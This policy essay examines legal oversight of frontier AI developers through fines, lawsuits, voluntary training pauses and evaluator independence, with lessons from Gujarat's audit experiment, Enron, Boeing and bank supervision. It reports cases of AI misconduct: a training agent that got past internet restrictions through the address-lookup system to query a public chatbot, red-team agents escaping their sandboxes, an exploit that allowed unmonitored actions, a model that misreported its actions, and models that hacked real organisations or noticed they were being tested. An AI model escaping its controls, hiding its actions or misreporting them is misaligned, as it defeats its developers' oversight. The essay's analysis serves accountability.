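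Uthmeier used Altman's own calls for a slower pace against him, writing that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

That pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could end it whenever it judged its safeguards sufficient. A court order would take that decision away from OpenAI. But the judge would have to decide who is qualified to approve a new model and what counts as a safeguard, and Florida has no frontier AI statute that settles either question. No court is known to have granted the request.

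### What a fine has to outweigh

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the expected fine exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If p is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, F is the fine and G is the gain, then:

p × F > G, or p > G ÷ F

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. A fine of 3% of $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. An annualised figure projects a recent month's sales over a whole year, so OpenAI's actual sales for 2025 were probably lower, which would make the fine slightly smaller.

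Suppose that skipping required safety work lets a developer release a new model sooner, and that each extra month of sales brings in $50 million of extra profit (an invented figure). The table shows how likely punishment must be to cancel out that gain.

| Delay avoided | Gain | Chance needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a 3% fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $50 million | Over 100% | 8.3% |
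| Three months | $150 million | Over 100% | 25% |
| Six months | $300 million | Over 100% | 50% |
| One year | $600 million | Over 100% | 100% |

A single $1 million fine can't deter any of these violations, even if the regulator catches every one. It would outweigh the gain only if the delay lasted less than about 14 hours. California could seek a separate fine for each violation, but it would need to prove at least 50 to cancel out one month's gain.

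Daily fines work better. Under the June draft in Congress, one violation lasting a month could cost a developer about $30 million, which is still less than the gain. Two violations over the same month could cost $60 million, and the developer would then lose money on average by breaking the rules if it had more than an 83% chance of being caught.

The EU's 3% fine looks much more effective, but 3% is the maximum, and the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate. The percentage also applies to the previous year's turnover, so if a developer's revenue triples in a year, a fine of 3% of the old figure is only 1% of the new one.

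A power to withdraw the model can make up for a small fine. If a regulator could keep the model off the market for six months, the developer would lose $300 million on top of the fine. With a fine of only $1 million, a 17% chance of punishment would then be enough to outweigh one month's gain ($50 million ÷ $301 million). This is a strong argument for giving American regulators the power to withdraw models as well as larger fines.

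The calculation leaves out some things companies care about. A developer might accept a large expected fine to stay ahead of its rivals, or obey a law with small fines to protect its reputation. Executives may also fear losing their own money. In its June complaint, the Florida Attorney General sought to hold Altman personally liable, which could worry him more than a fine on OpenAI.

### Expertise, courts and political will

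Sceptics of legal oversight doubt that governments know enough about AI to supervise it. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures takes ordinary auditing skills, but judging whether a new model could escape its developer's control is much harder. To do that, governments would have to recruit some of the researchers whom AI companies pay very well.

Regulators can find some of the expertise they need outside AI companies. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before resigning, thinks developers should learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that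 the June draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would pay for a substantial technical staff at the centre, which already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily.

Slow courts are a harder problem. California's public nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a settlement in 2019. Even a two-year lawsuit would last longer than several generations of AI models. Judges can issue temporary orders much sooner, which is what Florida wants, but they are understandably reluctant to shut down part of a business before a trial. A regulator like the European Commission, which can act first and defend its decision in court afterwards, is better suited to a fast-moving industry.

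A lack of political will may be the biggest obstacle to oversight imposed by law. Rebecca Kern, a journalist at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois AI laws before they passed. Companies can give lawmakers useful technical advice, but they are unlikely to propose giving an overseer the power to stop their work.

Some advocates have also accused OpenAI of intimidation. In 2025 the company subpoenaed Encode, a group that had helped draft SB 53, and demanded its communications about the bill. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied trying to silence critics and said the subpoenas concerned its legal fight with Elon Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

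Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. A strict federal law will therefore probably need either Trump's consent or substantial Republican support.

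State enforcement doesn't depend on either. Bonta, a Democrat, and Uthmeier, a Republican, have both taken OpenAI to court. A developer that persuades one attorney general to drop a case may still face the others, unless Congress pre-empts the laws they rely on.

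## The case against binding oversight now

Lawmakers might be wise to wait before binding AI developers, even if they have the votes. Some people think developers already restrain themselves well enough, which would make binding oversight unnecessary at any time. Others object only to the timing, because they think the science of testing AI is too young to support firm rules. Another objection is that rules slow useful work, protect the largest companies or help foreign rivals. This objection can apply to any binding rule, but its best-funded advocates say they want a national framework. Still others distrust the government as an overseer and would object less if someone else held the power.

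### Developers that stopped on their own

When the White House chose a voluntary accord with AI companies in September 2026, it relied on them to restrain themselves, and it had already seen one do so. In August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model with unusual hacking ability, because its own policy on dangerous capabilities required it to. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

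OpenAI and Anthropic also paused other work that year. Most of these pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. Developers use the word "environments" for the tasks together with the simulated computer systems where the model attempts them.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Company's public account |
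|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its training environments | About a month | 31 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training environments | 31 August |
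| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | 25 September |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date when announced | 28 September |

The companies made all five decisions themselves. OpenAI announced the summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) without naming the person or committee behind it. OpenAI did say that it would take its completed review of the Hugging Face attack to its Safety and Security Committee.

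These pauses are better evidence of self-restraint than most promises, because they cost the companies something. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts estimated that the company spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

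The companies also acted on problems that an outside inspector might easily have missed. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments and put them back only after fixing them.

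OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, though it had planned to sell the model within weeks. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting back to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was less inclined than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). No American law is known to have required OpenAI to hold the model back.

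#### What happened after OpenAI resumed

The best reply is that a company can pause training in good faith and still resume too soon. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's internet restrictions.

The agent's task was to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and it used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question returned the answer "The capital of France is Paris", it sent 18 more. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access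 the live internet".

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether this alert was one of the most serious.

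To its credit, OpenAI itself caught the agent, published an account and refused to resume training that model. It then had teams of agents attack its defences. They escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through flaws that remained after the summer's improvements and that OpenAI hadn't known about. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

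Outsiders had little chance to check whether OpenAI was ready. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this 22 days later. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

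Outsiders had even less information about Anthropic. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. Its pause was narrower than OpenAI's, so the two statements may be consistent, but outsiders could not have learned of the pause from the first statement.

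Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordination across the industry as soon as possible, and doesn't treat its own pauses as a substitute for common rules. The 2026 pauses lasted weeks and mostly dealt with faults that engineers could repair. A company might behave differently if it had no repair in sight and a competitor was about to overtake it.

### Tests that can't yet support firm rules

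Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early for audits because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests.

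She would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Competing companies can't easily share the details of their safety methods in private, but they could copy each other's methods from published work. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI could join the debate, and readers could tell whether an evaluator had been thorough or gone easy on the company.

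Cotra expects the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and internationally. She thinks these standards require a shared understanding of the present risks, which doesn't yet exist.

Other evaluators also acknowledge the limits of their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it was "very difficult" to make sure results meant much outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as researchers move from single models to groups of interacting agents. Models may also notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Still, Mallen said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that he sees strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal.

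GPT-6 Astra shows how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company tempted its models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The paper calls Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model to date". But the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both results may be correct, so whether Astra counted as safer or more dangerous than its predecessor under a law would have depended on which test the law required developers to pass.

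After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during outside evaluations, the company wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going beyond its instructions. If the law had required only the older checks, the models would presumably have passed and gone on sale with official approval.

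#### How accurate a test has to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that the law bans any model that fails a test. The test catches 60% of the dangerous models but fails 20% of the safe ones. The law blocks 6 dangerous models and 18 safe ones, and lets 4 dangerous models through. Ignoring any false confidence people have in those 4 because they passed, the ban does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than three times as bad as blocking a safe one (18 ÷ 6).

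If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, the law blocks 1 dangerous model for every 18 safe ones. The law is then worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 18 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Someone who fears a catastrophe could accept either figure, while someone who expects a costly but limited hack might accept neither. So people who agree about how poor the tests are can still disagree about whether to make them binding.

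#### Rules that companies can revise

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) sought a middle course between regulating too early and waiting too long. He worried that premature regulation, or even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, and drug regulators can require trials that measure defined effects on health. But AI might help with almost any task a human mind can do, so its risks are much broader and vaguer.

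However, Karnofsky thought that reaching a mature understanding could take decades. He proposed that companies develop safety policies the way they develop software, by publishing an early version, finding its faults and revising it often. Critics should then worry less about gaps in the first version and ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the questions it left open. Policymakers could encourage this process before imposing detailed rules.

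Later experience has weakened one part of his case. When discussing the risk of AI helping people make biological and chemical weapons, he wrote that there were no dangerous AI systems to study. Researchers still have much to learn about that risk, but they now have many cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Frequent revision also has a drawback when the company controls it, since Anthropic used that freedom to drop its pledge to pause.

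A government could borrow Karnofsky's method by giving binding rules an expiry date, as the June draft in Congress did for its audit requirements.

Some useful rules don't require mature science. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A legislature could require 20 days without deciding how safe a model must be. It could also require companies to publish more of the evidence that Cotra wants. Her argument is strong against laws that make a model's release depend on an uncertain test score, but it offers little reason to delay laws on testing time, access or disclosure.

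### Useful work, large companies and foreign rivals

Safeguards can obstruct people who would use AI for good. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems. During the September pause, OpenAI's agents were testing the company's own security when they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have exploited to run their own code. If a regulator had kept those agents switched off, the flaw might have gone unnoticed for longer.

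Giving trusted defenders earlier access, as OpenAI planned to do, is part of the answer. A regulator could allow the same exception. But officials usually get more blame for a disaster they permitted than for a benefit they delayed, so they might grant too few exceptions.

#### Who can afford the rules

Rules can also favour large companies because some compliance costs are roughly the same regardless of a company's size. A hypothetical $5 million annual audit would cost a developer with sales of $500 million 1% of its revenue, but a developer with sales of $20 billion 0.025%. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California does from some of its duties, but then a small company with a dangerous model faces weaker rules.

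Binding oversight now also risks letting the largest companies help write the rules. In May 2026 the administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to plan government reviews of new models. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. She notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A government that regulated now would depend heavily on the companies' advice.

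Yet some of the people with the most to gain from OpenAI's success are paying to oppose strict rules. Leading the Future, a political group active in at least 48 congressional races in 2026, opposes regulation that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave a combined $50 million, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

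These donors may sincerely believe that strict rules would harm the country, but their donations are hard to reconcile with the claim that such rules mainly protect OpenAI from competition. Anthropic has taken the other side in one important dispute by giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

Leading the Future doesn't say it opposes all binding rules. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework", and an affiliated group has run ads supporting one national standard in place of separate state rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, accuses industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" while funding opposition to candidates who support it. Leading the Future could answer him by naming a federal bill with real penalties that it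 would support.

#### Falling behind other countries

The Trump administration's stated policy is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which Hatheway links to fear of falling behind China. The chip maker Nvidia signed the White House's voluntary accord, but that alone doesn't show that it would oppose a binding one.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing power it uses to run them. With the same computing power, a developer that monitored nothing could do 20% more work than one that monitored everything at that rate. Over several years, the less careful developer might gain a substantial advantage.

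A national law would remove that disadvantage only among American developers. But OpenAI already pays for the monitoring voluntarily, presumably because it doesn't want to lose control of its own models. The two training pauses in the table delayed it by about 25 days in total, so a rule that caused similar delays would shorten any lead by less than a month. A long halt in one country would be harder to defend this way, but that is a stronger reason to seek an international agreement than to leave every developer without binding oversight.

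### A government with its own interests

Governments may want powerful AI for themselves. The administration's proposed review would have given federal officials early access to new models. According to Hatheway, one option was for the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House's cyber office and the director of national intelligence to oversee the review, although a bad result wouldn't necessarily have blocked a release.

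The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computer systems. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software could help it do this, so the agency's reviewers might be tempted to judge the model by its usefulness as well as its danger. A government that can block releases could also use that power to press a company for better terms on military work, or to punish a company that refused them.

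Hatheway shares some of this distrust, but she doesn't want to leave the decision to companies. She thinks a review by intelligence officials, influenced by the industry, would be no better than relying on a few executives. She also doubts that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is independent enough, since it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She favours a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and steady funding from noncommercial sources. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish the results.

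Such institutes could tell the public that a model was dangerous, but they would need legal authority to make an unwilling company give them access or to stop a release. Overseers inside a company also depend on the state, because they need its courts to enforce the charter. Anyone who distrusts the government too much to let it enforce any decision has to give up on binding oversight.

A more moderate version of the argument is that no single official should control access, testing and releases. Congress could let independent scientists examine a model, require the regulator to publish its reasons for blocking it, and allow the developer to appeal to a court. Each step would make it harder for a president to misuse the power, but would also take time. A developer could keep using a dangerous model until the decision was final, unless the regulator could suspend its use first.

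## Whether overseers stay honest when the overseen pay or admit them

Dividing power among several overseers helps only if they report what they find. Most AI evaluators depend on developers for access, and some also for money. Supporters of voluntary evaluation expect evaluators to stay honest anyway, because an evaluator has little to offer except its credibility and can publish its funding, its terms of access and its objections to redactions. Supporters of legal requirements expect dependence to bias the findings, often without anyone lying outright.

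Reputation can restrain an evaluator only if somebody is likely to catch a dishonest report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator gains future access worth 10 points from a lenient report but would lose 50 points if exposed. It then gains from leniency if the chance of exposure is below 20% (10 ÷ 50). If a developer's redactions cut that chance from 30% to 10%, the evaluator no longer has good reason to be honest.

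### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from audits of factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater.

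The scheme had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they could lose for filing a false report, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

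The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
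3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

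Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% fall. The difference was partly due to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

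Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so the owners of those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't separate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change. They also think the parts depended on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still measure nothing if there were no re-checks, and without random assignment auditors would still want to please plants that might hire them again.

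Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that funded part of the research. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose them. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to TaxTMI, a tax and law website. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian audits will also need pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

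### What carries over to AI

The finding most likely to carry over to other settings is that the same auditors report differently when someone other than the firm they audit chooses and pays them. It doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to factories. Duflo and colleagues believe all third-party audit markets have this conflict of interest, though they warn that their findings may not hold in other industries.

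The re-checks would be harder to copy for AI. The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team with the same equipment could show that an auditor's figure was false. Nobody has set a comparable limit for the risk of losing control of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators use different scoring methods and that the criteria for passing are often unwritten. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2025 that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly does things its users don't want, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. If two evaluators disagree about such a risk, one of them may have been lenient, or both may have judged honestly from weak evidence.

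Re-checks could start with some questions about AI that have checkable answers. A second evaluator could establish whether a monitoring system recorded everything an agent did, or whether the model a company released was the one it had submitted for testing.

Gujarat also had many more plants and auditors than AI has developers and evaluators. At least 34 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate frontier AI. Evaluators have to learn how a developer's systems work, so reassigning them often would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for similarly complex work, but longer assignments give evaluators more time to become friendly with the people they assess.

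A larger difference is that Gujarat's auditors didn't depend on the plants' goodwill for access. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, although about 30% of the plants in the study didn't submit one in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt. The experiment changed who chose and paid the auditors, but not the plants' duty to admit them. It therefore offers little evidence about unpaid evaluators who need the developer's permission for access.

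### Enron, Boeing and the banks

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000 Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron concealed debts and losses through off-the-books partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored Enron's misconduct to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2002 a Senate investigations subcommittee concluded that Enron's board had failed to ensure its auditor's independence, because it let Andersen do consulting and internal audit work as well.

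Arthur Andersen's reputation was worth far more than the fees Enron paid it, and the scandal destroyed the firm. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that client much more than the firm as a whole did. A similar problem could arise at an AI evaluator if the team assigned to one developer had more to gain from good relations with that developer than the evaluator as a whole did.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. Companies still pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left this requirement out of the Act. Brundage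 and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that such bias grows with the money at stake. Strobl and Xia (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

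The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the checking of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and the crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 found that delegating the checks created inherent conflicts of interest, and that some authorised employees had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

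The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging, so the company influenced government employees too. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve Boeing's authorised employees individually and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfered with their work. METR's team at Anthropic has an advantage over those employees, because Anthropic doesn't pay or promote the team's members.

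Anthropic admits that its comparison of embedded evaluators with bank examiners isn't perfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that banks can't refuse their examiners. But in 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded that regulators before the 2008 crisis had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it.

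A public regulator can depend on the companies it oversees almost as much as a private auditor does. Another Senate investigation found that the Office of Thrift Supervision, the main regulator of Washington Mutual, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years but hadn't forced it to correct them. The bank failed in 2008. The office's income came from fees paid by the institutions it supervised, with as much as 15% coming from Washington Mutual. Banks could also change regulators by changing their charters, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007.

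Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision and found that its staff hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't made it fix known weaknesses quickly enough. The supervisors had reported many problems honestly but failed partly at enforcement, which better pay arrangements wouldn't have fixed.

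### Who should pay AI evaluators

Each way of paying evaluators gives someone a lever over them, and the developer usually keeps one as well.

| Source of money | Who gains a lever | Lever the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer, which can hire someone else next time | Money and access |
| Donations | Donors, who decide which evaluators and risks to fund | Access |
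| A levy-funded pool | Whoever runs the pool and assigns the work | Access, and its contribution if the levy is voluntary |
| The state | Officials and legislators who set budgets and appoint managers | Lobbying, and access unless the law compels it |

Fees are the simplest funding to arrange, but Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. The small number of developers makes this worse, because an evaluator with only two equal clients loses half its income if it offends one, compared with 10% if it had ten.

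METR is funded by donations, which free it from that pressure, but it still has ties to the industry. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its staff. Until 2023 METR was a team at the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nothing suggests that he influences METR's findings about OpenAI, but someone worried about independence could reasonably ask whether he does.

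Donors may have their own preferences too. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI's dangers. Donors who fear a catastrophe might favour evaluators who find signs of one, which would bias the results against developers. Koivula and Tlaie object on more practical grounds that donations are unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators.

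One proposal would have leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to another company after a set period. Evaluators would also need a protected channel for reporting interference.

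This is the closest of the four options to Gujarat's reform, but the contributions would be voluntary. If three companies each gave $50 million and one withdrew in anger, the fund would lose a third of its income. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That might be the fastest way to start, but it would give the industry influence over the fund's rules.

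A government can pay evaluators from general taxation, so they don't need to please developers. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its evaluators are more vulnerable to ministers than to developers, because ministers could cut the institute's budget if its findings embarrassed them or drove investment away.

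Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer whose policy covers losses only up to $1 billion would pay the same for a $2 billion accident as for a $200 billion catastrophe, so it would have little reason to fund research that distinguishes the two risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model because there is little evidence about alternatives to developers' fees.

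### Dependence on access

None of these payment methods gives an evaluator a right of access. METR uses developers' free tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer that cut METR off could disrupt much more than one assessment. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected its work. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to future models.

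A developer can also obstruct an evaluation without refusing it. Brundage and colleagues describe low limits on how often evaluators can query a model, unannounced switches to weaker versions when demand is high, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate its results. These problems may be accidents, so an evaluator that suspects bad faith would have trouble proving it. Companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data, and such training could inflate later results.

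Anthropic's secrecy rules also have a drawback. Clubic reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This helps prevent leaks, but if the team becomes too sympathetic to Anthropic, some of the colleagues who would be best placed to notice can't warn it.

Giving evaluators a legal right of entry would weaken the developer's leverage over them. The bank cases suggest that evaluators would still need protection from becoming too close to the people they assess. Rotation could help, and Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that large banks already have rotating examiners.

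### How to test evaluators' honesty

A trial like Gujarat's could assign evaluators to some AI models at random and let developers choose the evaluators for others. With so few models, it would be hard to tell a real difference between the groups from chance. Suppose that randomly assigned evaluators reported high risk in 10 of 20 assessments, and evaluators chosen by developers reported it in 6 of 20. Even if both groups were equally strict, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

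Blind re-assessment could work with fewer cases. Two evaluators would receive the same unredacted evidence and reach their conclusions separately, with the developer choosing and paying only one of them. They would have to swap roles at random between cases, since one might be stricter by temperament. Suppose they disagreed on 8 of 20 cases, and the developer's evaluator was more lenient in 7 of those 8. If neither tended to be more lenient, a result at least this favourable to the developer would occur only about 3.5% of the time.

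These comparisons would show whether payment changed the findings, but not which evaluator was right about the danger. Planted faults could help determine that. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A regulator could have someone switch off one of the monitors in a sealed test system without telling the developer's managers or the evaluators. The people running the trial would then know what an honest and competent evaluator should report.

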